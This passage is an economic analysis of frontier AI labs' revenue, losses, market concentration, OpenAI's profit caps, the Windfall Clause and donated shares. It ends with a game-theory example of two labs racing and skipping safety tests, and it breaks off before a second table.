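These payments stretch over about two decades. Spread evenly, they would come to $45 billion a year, two thirds of Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If its revenue reached the $200 billion in the worked case, they would equal 22% of it. The actual schedule is unlikely to be even, and Anthropic will probably need to buy more.

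Long contracts lower the price of computing but make profit more sensitive to competition. In the worked case, the lab has $200 billion in revenue and $140 billion in costs, including tax. Suppose those costs are fixed and a price war cuts the lab's prices by 20%. Users get the same models for less, and the lab's revenue falls to $160 billion and its profit from $60 billion to $20 billion.

Several of Anthropic's suppliers can gain whether or not its profits meet expectations. Google and Amazon sell it computing power, own part of it and offer competing models. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through cloud marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If Anthropic's profits disappoint, these companies lose on their shares, but they may still collect payments for computing and commissions on sales.

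### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. In the second quarter, it lost $10.1 billion on revenue of $6.7 billion. Its adjusted margin improved from −150% to −109% because revenue grew faster than the loss.

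Revenue rose by $3.3 billion and costs by about $4.1 billion, so OpenAI spent roughly $1.24 more for each extra dollar it took in. Some of that spending will pay off later if it produces better models, but a company can't become profitable while its costs rise by more dollars than its revenue.

The adjusted loss also excludes $2.6 billion of stock-based pay, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of *The Wall Street Journal*'s article. Including it brings the loss to $13.5 billion, or $1.35 for every dollar of revenue. This loss differs from the cash OpenAI used because some expenses require no immediate payment and some equipment payments count as expenses only later.

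OpenAI's margin is not directly comparable with Anthropic's because the two labs count partner sales differently. On a $100 sale with $20 for the cloud partner and $60 of other costs, the margin would be 20% by Anthropic's method and 25% by OpenAI's. Such differences are far too small to explain the gap between 15% and −109%.

OpenAI's value capture is currently negative by the definition used here. Investors cover its losses while users benefit and suppliers get paid. Covering those losses may be a sensible investment, as it was for many companies that lost money while growing, but it doesn't show that OpenAI will eventually keep a large share of the value it creates. Anthropic's accounts are better evidence that a frontier lab can make money, though at margins far below the 30% in the worked case.

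### Why venture returns cannot show what users received

Venture data record what shareholders paid and what they got back. Suppose one lab creates $667 billion a year in value for its users and keeps 9% of it as profit, while another creates $4 trillion and keeps 1.5%. Each earns about $60 billion a year and, at 25 times profit, is worth $1.5 trillion. An investor who bought at the same price and suffered the same dilution would get the same return multiple from either lab. If users pay each lab $200 billion a year, the first leaves them $467 billion a year better off and the second $3.8 trillion.

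More data on returns would not help, because the records don't include how much value each company created or what share of it the company kept. A 10x return may come from a very useful product, from a company that kept an unusually large share of a modest benefit, or from a buyer who later paid too much for the shares. A return of zero is just as ambiguous, since a start-up can fail after competitors copy its idea and sell it cheaply to millions of people, and the database will show only the lost investment.

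Forecasters need evidence about users to estimate how much of AI's value goes to them. They could measure how much time or money AI saves, compare that with what customers pay, and track how prices change as competitors catch up. Nordhaus could estimate the split because the data covered productivity and prices as well as profits.

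## What skewed returns say about market concentration

About 6% of Horsley Bridge's investments produced 60% of its returns. Those figures describe how gains are spread across a portfolio, and most companies in a venture portfolio don't compete with each other. Market concentration describes how sales are divided among companies competing for the same customers, so skewed returns don't imply that one or two labs will dominate AI.

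### Two portfolios with identical returns

Suppose two funds, Alder and Birch, both put $1 million into each of ten start-ups. In each fund, one start-up returns 50x, one returns 3x, one returns the original investment and seven return nothing. Each fund gets back $54 million, 93% of it from one company.

Alder's start-ups are in ten different industries. Its winner makes hearing aids and has 5% of its market, as does each of its 19 rivals. Alder's failures include a brewery and a drone company, which lost no customers to the hearing aid maker. All ten of Birch's start-ups sell software for planning hospital shifts. Birch's winner has 90% of that market, and most of the others failed because it took their customers.

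Both funds would have the same list of return multiples, so someone who inferred a monopoly from the 50x return would be right about Birch and wrong about Alder. An ordinary return doesn't rule out a monopoly either, because the investor may have paid full price for it.

*Power Laws Are Everywhere Not Just in Venture Capital* (Walker, 2026) reports that the ten largest companies in the S&P 500 made up 36% of the index's value in mid-2026, up from about 17% in 2015. The ten include NVIDIA, which sells chips, and Meta, which sells advertising. Some of them may well have a monopoly in their own business, but we can't tell which from their weight in the index.

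### How far the labs concentrate venture returns

Venture returns are extremely concentrated across portfolios. In its mid-year *Venture Monitor*, PitchBook (2026) expected the listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic to generate more value than all exits by American venture-backed companies since 2000. It estimated that the next ten largest unicorns would together be worth $843 billion if they listed, less than OpenAI alone.

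*三家AI公司估值超5万亿美元、超过45年科技IPO首日估值总和，VC“分散投资”逻辑正在失效* (鲍) uses data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, to compare SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic with the 3,365 technology companies that listed between 1980 and 2025. The 3,365 companies were worth a combined $4.1 trillion on their first day of trading, against more than $5 trillion for the other three, assuming that Anthropic would list at $2 trillion. Using Anthropic's outstanding shares at its first-day closing price, and OpenAI's November valuation, the three are worth about $4.5 trillion. That is still more than the 3,365 companies, though OpenAI has yet to list.

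The comparison exaggerates how much has changed. It ignores inflation, and it counts each older company at its value on the day it listed. Amazon was worth less than $1 billion when it listed in 1997, so nearly all its growth is missing from the $4.1 trillion. Anthropic had its equivalent growth while it was still private, so its first-day value includes that growth.

The investment manager Commonfund found that the top 1% of venture-backed exits since 2023 produced about 80% of total exit value, or about 45% without SpaceX, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic, OpenAI Are Making Other AI Bets Feel Like Second Prize*. These figures imply that SpaceX accounted for roughly 64% of all exit value in the period. Fortune (2026) reported in July that SpaceX's listing supplied $1.7 trillion of the year's $2.2 trillion in exit value so far, and its purchase of xAI another $250 billion. The $2.2 trillion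 total partly counts xAI twice, because SpaceX already owned it when it listed.

SpaceX is mainly a rocket and satellite company, so most of this concentration has little to do with who sells AI models, but it matters a lot to investors. Fortune (2026) reported just before SpaceX listed that only about 20% of active venture investors held a stake in any of the three companies. The rest could have a poor decade even if the venture industry as a whole has its best.

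### Measuring concentration in the market for AI

Economists and competition authorities often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every company's market share in percent. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal companies score 10 × 10², or 1,000. The hearing aid market scores 500, and the market for shift-planning software scores at least 8,100. Under the 2023 American merger guidelines, a market above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

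In mid-2026, Anthropic had a run rate of about $65 billion and OpenAI about $40 billion. If they were the whole market, their shares would be 61.9% and 38.1%:

HHI = 61.9² + 38.1² = 3,832 + 1,451 ≈ 5,300

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index can't fall below 5,000 for two companies, so this score mostly reflects the decision to count only two. Estimates from the research newsletter Exponential View, cited by You and Bye, put all generative AI revenue at about $175 billion a year in June and close to $200 billion in August. In a market of $190 billion, Anthropic's share is 34.2% and OpenAI's is 21.1%, and together they contribute only about 1,600 points (1,170 + 443) to the index.

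The full index also depends on who earns the other $85 billion.

| Market | Anthropic | OpenAI | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two labs only | 62% | 38% | 5,300 |
| All generative AI, with the rest split among many tiny sellers | 34% | 21% | 1,600 |
| All generative AI, with the rest split equally among four companies | 34% | 21% | 2,100 |
| All generative AI, many tiny sellers, OpenAI's sales counted by Anthropic's method | 34% | 29% | 2,000 |

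The last row shows how the accounting method changes the index even when customers' purchases stay the same. Counting sales through cloud companies by Anthropic's method raises OpenAI's September run rate from $50 billion to about $70 billion. The same 40% increase raises the mid-2026 figure from $40 billion to $56 billion. If the $190 billion already includes those sales as the cloud companies' revenue, the index rises from 1,600 to 2,000, crossing the 1,800 threshold.

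Market definition matters even more. The $190 billion includes companies that build products on the labs' models, and many of these are the labs' customers as much as their competitors. To define a market, competition authorities usually imagine that one company owns every product in a proposed market and raises prices by about 5%. If the increase would lose money because too many customers would leave, the proposed market is too narrow, and the authorities add the products those customers would switch to. If a price rise on frontier models would send most customers to open-weight models, open-weight models belong in the market.

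Market concentration could differ by task. If prices rose, a company summarizing emails might switch to an open model at once, while a bank using a coding agent on its payment systems might accept even a large increase. A lab with a third of all generative AI revenue could therefore have nearly all of one market and almost none of another.

### Whether winners rise and fall together

A base rate gives the chance that one company succeeds. Forecasting market structure also requires the chance that several succeed at once, which depends on how correlated their outcomes are.

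*Beyond Picking Winners* (Liang, Koyluoglu and colleagues, 2026) models the success of 9,255 venture deals, using data on whether each founder had started a company before, where the company was, what it sold and whether it succeeded. In the model, each deal has a hidden score, made up partly of factors it shares with similar deals and partly of its own luck, and it succeeds if the score crosses a threshold. The threshold sets the deal's own chance of success, and the shared factors set how often deals succeed together. Statisticians call this a Gaussian copula because the hidden scores follow a bell curve.

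Liang and colleagues then ran 50,000 simulations of 40-deal portfolios, with and without the shared factors. The table gives their results for a portfolio spread across markets.

| Result | Independent deals | Correlated deals |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Standard deviation | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| Chance of no successes | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| Chance of ten or more successes | 1.0% | 10.3% |

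The average doesn't change because it is just the sum of the deals' separate chances. The spread changes because good and bad luck no longer cancel out. If n deals each succeed with probability p, and the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ, then

variance = n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 40 deals, ρ is multiplied by 39, so a correlation of about 0.07 is enough to produce the increase in the table. A correlation that small would be hard to notice between any two companies.

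Liang and colleagues' estimate of how strongly deal outcomes are correlated is unreliable. They based it on how often both deals in a pair succeeded. Among repeat founders, 32.5% of deals succeeded, and both succeeded in 10.5% of all pairs. But 10.5% is 32.5% squared, allowing for rounding. Counting every pair in a group always gives this result, however closely the deals are linked, so it isn't evidence of correlation. Their model produced a correlation because they assumed success rates instead of using the observed ones. They assumed an average of 17.3% for repeat founders, which would make both deals succeed in only 3% of pairs if the deals were independent, and the estimated correlation made up part of the difference between 3% and 10.5%. Comparing deals made in the same year with deals made years apart would be a better test.

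Liang and colleagues warn that their data overstate success rates, because deals with a visible outcome tend to be the better ones. About 9% of the deals in their data succeeded, compared with about 2% in the wider population. At 2%, a portfolio of 40 would average 0.8 successes, not 4.4. They are right that correlation would still widen the spread, but the effect in their model would be smaller. With the same links between the hidden scores, the standard deviation would rise by roughly 40%, compared with 90% in the table.

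The mathematical point holds despite these problems and applies to the labs. Suppose each of two labs has a 40% chance of being worth $5 trillion in 2036.

| How the labs' fortunes are linked | Both succeed | Exactly one succeeds | Neither succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 16% | 48% | 36% |
| They rise or fall together | 40% | 0% | 60% |
| Only one can win | 0% | 80% | 20% |

The expected number of winners is 0.8 in every row, so a forecaster with exactly the right base rate still couldn't tell which row is closest to the truth.

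OpenAI and Anthropic share many risks, which pushes them towards the middle row. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) sorts the links between AI companies into layers such as capital, hardware, infrastructure, data and models. The two labs compete in the models layer but depend on many of the same companies in the layers beneath it. Both would be hurt by an earthquake that stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan, a discovery that larger models had stopped improving, or open-weight models good enough for most customers. Nvidia, Microsoft, Altimeter, Coatue and Fidelity have all invested in both labs, Kyle Stanford of PitchBook told Fortune (2026). If these investors had to cut back, both labs might struggle to raise money at the same time. PitchBook warned in its mid-year report that so much reliance on one theme increases the risk of a broad correction.

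Competition for the same customers pushes the other way, towards the bottom row. The shared risks probably matter most for whether AI pays off at all, and competition for who benefits if it does. The study is little help here. Its estimate for shocks that affect every company was zero, but Liang and colleagues explain that their method cannot separate such shocks from the other shared factors.

### The case for few winners

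The economic case for concentration rests on fixed costs, not on venture returns. Training a frontier model costs about the same whether a thousand people use it or a hundred million. If staying at the frontier costs $20 billion a year, that is 10% of revenue for a lab with $200 billion in sales and all of it for a lab with $20 billion. The larger lab can charge less, spend more on research, or both. A market is called a natural monopoly when one company can serve everyone more cheaply than two or more could.

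In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023), Vipra and Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, while models behind the frontier face much stronger competition. In *Concentrating intelligence* (2025), Korinek and Vipra described competition among leading developers as fierce but thought economies of scale could still tip the market towards one or a few of them.

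The number of labs the market can support depends on whether revenue grows faster than the cost of competing. Epoch AI estimated that the cost of training a frontier model grew about 2.4-fold a year, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined run rate more than quadrupled in 2025. If technology alone determined costs, the market could support more labs as revenue outgrew them. But labs choose how much to spend. If they respond to a larger market by training larger models, the cost of entry rises with the market and the number of labs may stay small.

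A lab with many customers can also see where its models fail and use that experience to train better ones, which attract more customers. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) identifies training directly on user feedback as a way for closed labs to pull ahead of open-weight models. This advantage would be weaker where customers refuse to let a lab train on their data.

OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60% of the venture money committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026). Investors who expect only two winners, and fund only those two, make that outcome more likely because other start-ups then can't afford the chips. In this way, skewed returns might cause a concentrated market if investors take past skew as a reason to fund only the leaders.

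### The case against a lasting leader

Anthropic's rise is the best evidence that a large lead doesn't protect a lab for long. At the start of 2025, its run rate was less than a fifth of OpenAI's, but by mid-2026 it was higher. For these two labs alone, the concentration index fell from about 7,400 at the start of 2025 to 5,800 a year later and 5,300 in mid-2026. The fall shows that the market became more even, but not that the leader changed, because the index would be the same if the two companies swapped places.

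It is less certain which lab leads if both use Anthropic's accounting method, which puts them about level in September. But by either method, Anthropic caught up in under two years with a rival that started with far more revenue and the industry's best-known product.

The best open-weight models are also close behind the best closed ones. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 they have trailed by an average of four months on its index of model capability.

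That estimate may be too favourable to open models. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Some developers probably tune their models to the public tests, knowingly or not. The private results are closer to what a customer with an unusual task would experience.

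Most customers may not switch to open models even if the gap is short. Interconnects observes that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so many users keep paying for them while open models catch up on older tasks. Open models can hold a large share of routine work without weakening a lab's position in the newest and most profitable work. But they make it harder for a leading lab to slow down, because anything it stops improving will have a cheap substitute within a year.

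Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet compete with the independent AI labs but don't need to make money from AI yet. They can fund much of their AI spending with profits from other businesses, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have to raise capital (Mauboussin and Callahan, 2026, *Public to Private Equity in the United States*). The spending has sharply reduced all three companies' free cash flow, so they won't wait indefinitely for AI profits. Still, Alphabet could keep Gemini at the frontier through several bad years that would force an independent lab to sell itself.

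If OpenAI and Anthropic both ran out of money, their customers would probably move to three or four of the largest companies in the world. Those companies make a monopoly by either lab less likely, but they may not make the market much less concentrated. Four companies with equal market shares would give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 2,500.

### What would tell a monopoly from changing leaders

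We can't tell from valuations how concentrated the AI market will be, because investors would pay a high price either for a lab they expected to dominate for decades or for one of several labs in an enormous market. Data on customers, prices and new models would be more useful.

| Evidence | Expected under a lasting monopoly | Expected if leaders keep changing |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sales over several generations of models | The same lab stays first | First place changes hands |
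| The leader raises the price of an unchanged model | Most customers stay | Many customers leave within months |
| The leader releases a disappointing model | Sales hold up | Sales move to rivals |
| Gap to the next lab on private tests | It grows with each generation | It closes after each release |
| New developers | None reaches the frontier | Some reach it |

The second and third rows are the most informative because they show whether customers can leave. High sales alone don't show this, since a lab with the best model will sell a lot whether or not its customers can leave. OpenAI's flat revenue after the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and Anthropic's rise both fit the right-hand column. The case would be convincing only if the customers who left OpenAI appeared in a rival's sales.

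The last row supports the opposite conclusion. Of the twenty prominent developers that started between 2015 and 2023, only OpenAI and Anthropic have built very large businesses, and xAI, the newest serious contender, had Elon Musk's money. The evidence so far fits a small group of companies that take turns leading better than it fits a monopoly or an open market. Such a group would probably score well above 1,800 on the index most of the time, with a different company in the lead every year or two.

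That pattern could end. AltaVista and Yahoo both led internet search in the 1990s, before Google took around 90% of the market and kept it for well over a decade. Someone writing in 1999 could have cited the rapid turnover as proof that no search engine would last. If one lab automates its research well before the others, the years of changing leaders in AI might also prove to be an early phase. A lead on private tests that keeps growing through two or three generations, while rivals have access to similar computing power, would suggest that this is happening.

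## Profit caps, windfall commitments and donated shares

A lab that earned most of the profit from AI would make its shareholders extremely rich. OpenAI once limited how much its investors could earn for this reason, and researchers at Oxford drafted a contract under which AI companies would give away part of any windfall profits. Both arrangements pay out only if a lab succeeds on a scale that almost no company has reached. Their value therefore depends on the most extreme outcomes, for which the data are worst.

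If every venture investor had agreed to give a charity everything they earned above 100x, the charity's expected share of all returns would depend heavily on the assumed return distribution. It would be 72% under the Moonfire power law (α = 2.05), 27% if α were 2.2, and 3% under the lognormal that roughly matches Correlation's data. The published figures aren't enough to determine which estimate is right.

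### OpenAI's capped profits

OpenAI began as a non-profit and set up a for-profit company in March 2019 because it needed billions of dollars for computing power. OpenAI (2019) announced that it would cap first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment and give the non-profit anything beyond that. It also capped employees' returns. A speaker from OpenAI in STVP's *Corporate Structure for AI Companies* (2024) compares a capped stake to a bond, because the company owes nothing more once it has paid a fixed amount.

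The 100x limit applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated a separate cap with each investor and expected the caps to fall as it progressed. According to *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, a collection of public statements, chief executive Sam Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". Microsoft, which joined after the first round, invested about $13 billion through early 2023. In planning documents from that time, it targeted a return of $92 billion, or about 7x (Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026)). This target wasn't necessarily Microsoft's cap, but it shows why the later limits mattered more. A 100x return on $50 million is $5 billion, while a 7x return on $13 billion is over $90 billion.

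The press reported in 2023 that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, but OpenAI never acknowledged this. At that rate, a 100x cap in 2025 would become about 250x in 2030, 620x in 2035 and 1,540x in 2040. Very few companies grow by 20% a year for decades, so a stake that had not reached the cap early would probably never reach it.

### When the first investors would have reached the cap

Khosla Ventures invested $50 million in OpenAI in 2019 at a $1 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune (2023) reported that this bought a 5% stake. Khosla's cap was therefore $5 billion, or 100 times its investment. Without dilution, the stake would have reached the cap once OpenAI was worth $100 billion. With dilution, the required valuation is $100 billion divided by the fraction of the stake that Khosla kept.

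| Fraction of the stake kept | Valuation at which the stake reaches 100x | First major OpenAI valuation above it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 billion | $157 billion, October 2024 |
| 50% | $200 billion | $300 billion, March 2025 |
| 25% | $400 billion | $500 billion, October 2025 |
| 12% | $833 billion | $852 billion, March 2026 |
| 4% | $2.5 trillion | Not yet |

Khosla's dilution isn't public. OpenAI disclosed that funding rounds shortly before October 2025 cut Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to about 27%, so Microsoft kept 83% of its stake through those rounds alone. Khosla invested earlier and must have kept less. The University of Michigan's 100x return would imply that Khosla kept about 12% of its original stake, if the university paid the same price as Khosla and calculated its return at the $852 billion valuation. Pipeline Road's estimate of 30x to 40x for first-round investors would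 imply only about 4%, unless it counts a later, more expensive round as the first. Khosla's stake probably reached 100x on paper in 2025 or 2026, but the evidence is limited.

The cap applied to what OpenAI paid out, and a company with OpenAI's losses has no profits to distribute, so reaching the cap on paper would not have sent any money to the non-profit. In September 2025, 73 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 50% chance that OpenAI would reach the first-round cap by 2035 (Metaculus' *Will OpenAI reach its profit cap for the first round of investors* (2020)).

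Assuming Khosla kept 25% of its stake, a fixed 100x cap would have taken effect at a valuation of $400 billion. The reported 20% annual increase from 2025 would have raised that threshold to about $2.5 trillion by 2035.

### What replaced the caps

OpenAI removed the caps in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit company into a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the company, worth about $130 billion. It will also receive more shares if OpenAI's value grows more than tenfold within 15 years, from $500 billion to more than about $5 trillion.

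Altman's explanation was that caps made sense when one lab seemed likely to dominate, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people do.) *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, published on the day of the restructuring, replies that caps matter only if OpenAI does extremely well, so investors would be unlikely to fight to remove them unless they saw a real chance of that. This argument is fair for the 100x cap but weaker for later investors, because a single-digit cap could limit their gains even if OpenAI became only a very successful technology company. Funding was also immediately at stake, since SoftBank could have cut its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*.

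Whether the non-profit got a good deal depends on how much OpenAI will eventually be worth. The total that OpenAI could have owed its capped investors and staff isn't public, so the next table uses an assumed $1 trillion. It compares what the non-profit would get under the caps with what it would get from a 26% stake, ignoring later dilution and the extra shares. *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* derives the highest value, $30.9 trillion, from the economist Anton Korinek's estimates of what AGI could be worth.

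| Eventual value of OpenAI | Non-profit's part under the caps | Non-profit's part with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
| $30.9 trillion | $29.9 trillion | $8 trillion |

The 26% stake is better for the non-profit if OpenAI ends up worth less than about $1.35 trillion, and the caps are better above that. If a forecaster gives these outcomes chances of 61%, 35%, 4% and 0%, the expected amounts are almost identical, at $248 billion under the caps and $245 billion with the stake. Moving one percentage point from the lowest outcome to the highest raises them to $547 billion and $324 billion. To compare the two arrangements, a forecaster would have to know whether the chance of a $30 trillion company is 0% or 1%, and no one can determine that from the record of past companies.

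The extra shares recover some of what the non-profit gave up. The article cites a report that they could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars if OpenAI's valuation reached $5 trillion. Under these assumptions, the gap at that valuation is $2.7 trillion.

### The Windfall Clause

A cap limits what each investor can earn. *The Windfall Clause* (O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) instead proposed a limit based on the size of the company's profits. An AI company would sign a binding contract to donate a rising share of any enormous profits, well before it had any prospect of earning them. OpenAI helped fund the work.

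The contract measures annual profit before tax as a percentage of gross world product, so the thresholds rise as the world economy grows. O'Keefe and colleagues illustrate it with a schedule like income tax brackets. The company gives nothing from profits up to 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. They call profits above 1% of gross world product a windfall, and found no company that had ever earned one.

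Gross world product is around $120 trillion, so the 1% threshold is $1.2 trillion a year. The most profitable companies today earn very roughly $200 billion before tax, a sixth of that.

| Annual profit before tax | Share of gross world product | Donation | Donation as a share of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $120 billion | 0.1% | Nothing | 0% |
| $200 billion | 0.17% | $0.8 billion | 0.4% |
| $1.2 trillion | 1% | $10.8 billion | 0.9% |
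| $2.4 trillion | 2% | $251 billion | 10% |
| $12 trillion | 10% | $2.2 trillion | 18% |

Labs are very far from the threshold. Anthropic's third-quarter operating profit before donation charges, about $5.7 billion annualized, would have to grow about 210-fold to reach it. A lab at the threshold would be worth $22.5 trillion, 15 times Anthropic's value at its listing, if it paid a quarter of its profit in tax and investors valued it at 25 times its after-tax profit. A lab could therefore return 10x to someone who bought at the listing without owing more than 1% of its profit at any point.

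### What the promise is worth

Suppose two forecasters agree that a lab has a 10% chance of earning at least $120 billion a year before tax, and disagree only about how likely larger profits are. One thinks profits ten times as large are a hundred times as rare (a power law with α = 3), and the other thinks they are ten times as rare (α = 2). Both treat $12 trillion a year as the highest possible profit.

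| | Thinner tail (α = 3) | Heavier tail (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least $120 billion | 10% | 10% |
| Chance of at least $1.2 trillion | 0.1% | 1% |
| Expected donation from the 1% bracket | $0.11 billion a year | $0.28 billion a year |
| Expected donation from the 20% bracket | $0.22 billion a year | $5.5 billion a year |
| Total expected donation | $0.32 billion a year | $5.8 billion a year |

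The heavier tail makes the same contract worth 18 times as much. Almost all the difference comes from profits larger than any company has ever earned.

The clause's expected cost also depends on how soon payments might begin. O'Keefe and colleagues calculate this cost for a company that signed in 2019, assuming a 1% chance that it would owe $488 billion a year from 2060 onwards. Discounted at 10% a year, the expected cost is about $650 million, not far above the $414 million that the largest corporate donor gave in 2015 (both in 2010 dollars). The expected cost is this low mostly because of the 41-year wait. For a company that signs in 2026 and might owe the same amount from 2035, the same formula gives about $19 billion.

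The legal case for the clause depends on its expected cost being low. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where courts give managers wide freedom to make donations as long as the amounts are reasonable. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost on the day of signing, as it would judge an executive's share options. In 2005 Facebook, then worth $100 million, gave Mark Zuckerberg options that later brought in over $5.3 billion. Had anyone known the outcome, the grant would have been absurdly high pay for a company of that size. The argument gets harder to make as a lab's chance of a windfall rises, though a public benefit corporation probably has more room for such a promise than an ordinary company.

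No frontier lab appears to have signed a Windfall Clause. OpenAI's profit caps were the closest equivalent and lasted six and a half years. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that companies would become less willing to sign as windfall profits became more likely.

### Objections to the clause

A company with windfall profits would be among the most powerful organizations in the world, and it might refuse to pay. Suppose it owes $251 billion and thinks a court has a 40% chance of making it pay. Refusing then has an expected cost of about $100 billion plus legal fees, which looks much cheaper than paying. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest choosing courts with wide reach, making the company pay the other side's legal fees, and giving the body that distributes the money a stake in the company. They accept that these measures can't completely prevent the problem. The stake is probably the most useful,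 because the distributor would already own the shares when the dispute began.

The company could also try to pay its profits to shareholders before the donation is due. This would be illegal if the promise is legally binding, because a binding donation counts as a debt and a company can only pay dividends from what remains after its debts. A non-binding promise lacks this protection. Moving profits to a subsidiary should also fail, provided the contract covers the whole group's accounts.

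It is much easier to avoid making a profit in the first place. A lab can spend almost any amount on chips, research and staff, becoming larger and more valuable while owing no donations. O'Keefe and colleagues consider basing donations on the company's market value instead, which managers can't push down without angering shareholders. But a company might then owe money in a year when it made a loss.

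Investors may prefer companies that haven't signed the clause, which would put the more public-spirited labs at a disadvantage. In the example with two forecasters, the clause takes at most 1.4% of the lab's expected profit under the thinner tail and 8.6% under the heavier one. It therefore deters investors most when it would be most valuable to the public. To address this, O'Keefe and colleagues propose donating shares instead of cash and giving new investors a prior claim on the profits. That would protect new investors, but older shareholders would bear more of the cost, and the public's portion could shrink with every funding round. O'Keefe and colleagues say the clause may not be worth pursuing if it unavoidably creates bad incentives.

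Someone also has to decide who gets the money. O'Keefe and colleagues want to limit powerful people's influence over that decision, but they also suggest giving companies some say, because otherwise companies may not sign a windfall commitment. American courts have allowed managers to send corporate donations to their favourite charities. Possible safeguards include elected decision-makers, written reasons for each major decision and outside review. OpenAI's restructuring shows how hard it is to keep a company and its charity apart, since all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board.

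A clause signed only by labs would not cover windfalls that go to other companies. Nvidia is far closer to the thresholds than any lab, and if chip makers keep most of the profit from AI, the labs will owe nothing under their promises. They will also owe nothing if competition passes the gains to customers, though the public will then have already benefited through lower prices.

O'Keefe and colleagues are themselves "not very confident" that companies should adopt the clause.

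### Shares already promised

Donated shares can be valuable even without a windfall. The OpenAI Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, made up of $140.2 billion in shares and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That makes the foundation the largest charity in the United States by assets. If the rights to further shares are the ones that pay out only after OpenAI has grown tenfold, 16% of the charity's recorded wealth depended on OpenAI passing about $5 trillion, a value only Nvidia had reached by then.

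The value of the foundation's shares depends on OpenAI's valuation in its latest funding round. The shares were worth about $130 billion in October 2025 and about $200 billion by May 2026 (Quartz (2026)). $200 billion is about 23% of OpenAI's $852 billion valuation that spring, so dilution had probably already reduced the foundation's stake from the original 26%. The same percentage of $1.25 trillion is around $290 billion.

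The foundation has spent very little of this so far. It gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, or 0.02% of its year-end assets. It then approved $1 billion of grants over eight months in 2026 and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology site that summarized a *New York Times* report. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which would be over $8 billion on assets of $167 billion. The foundation can't easily sell shares in a private company, and selling a large block could lower the price. It has said it will spend $25 billion on health and making society more resilient to AI, so only part of the money will go to AI safety.

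In January 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Many employees have also promised to donate shares, and Anthropic matches such donations. If the founders together own 10% of the fully diluted shares, their pledge was worth $120 billion at the listing price and about $176 billion two weeks later, on 3 December. Such a pledge may not be legally binding, and it lets the donor choose the cause and the timing.

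Until recently, philanthropists probably spent well under $1 billion a year on AI safety, so even a small part of these shares could change the field. The field's budget would then also depend on the price of a few stocks. Suppose a fund for AI safety receives $10 billion of Anthropic shares and plans to give away $1 billion a year. If the price falls by 60%, the fund has $4 billion and must cut its grants or close within a few years. If it had sold half the shares at the start, it would have $7 billion. But if the price triples, selling half at the start leaves the fund with $20 billion instead of $30 billion.

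Some donors might keep the shares deliberately, because if AI advances quickly, lab shares will probably be worth more and money for AI safety may also be more useful. Investors call this mission hedging, which means holding assets that do well when the problem a donor cares about gets worse. The hedge fails if AI becomes powerful and dangerous while competition keeps the labs' profits low, or if the profits go to a different lab. The donors' shares would then have lost much of their value when safety organizations most needed money.

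## How expected payoffs affect safety decisions and control of the labs

The prospect of huge profits can affect safety long before anyone earns or donates them. If the first lab to build a very powerful model will earn far more than the second, each lab has a stronger incentive to finish first and may cut back on testing to save time.

### A race between two labs

Suppose two equally capable labs, Larch and Maple, can each release a new model now or test it for six months first. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning the market. If only one tests, the other has an 80% chance of winning. The winner's model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster if tested and 10% if not. After a disaster, neither lab earns anything. Otherwise, the winner earns $1 trillion and the loser earns $100 billion. The table gives Larch's expected earnings.

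| | Maple tests | Maple skips testing |
|---|---|---|
| Larch tests | $545 billion | $270 billion |
| Larch skips testing | $740 billion | $495 billion |

Larch and Maple each earn more by skipping the tests, whatever the other does, so both skip them. Each lab then expects to earn about $50 billion less than if both had tested, and the chance of a disaster is 10% instead of 1%.

The next table changes the prizes and adds a loss that each lab would suffer in a disaster, on top of its missing earnings.

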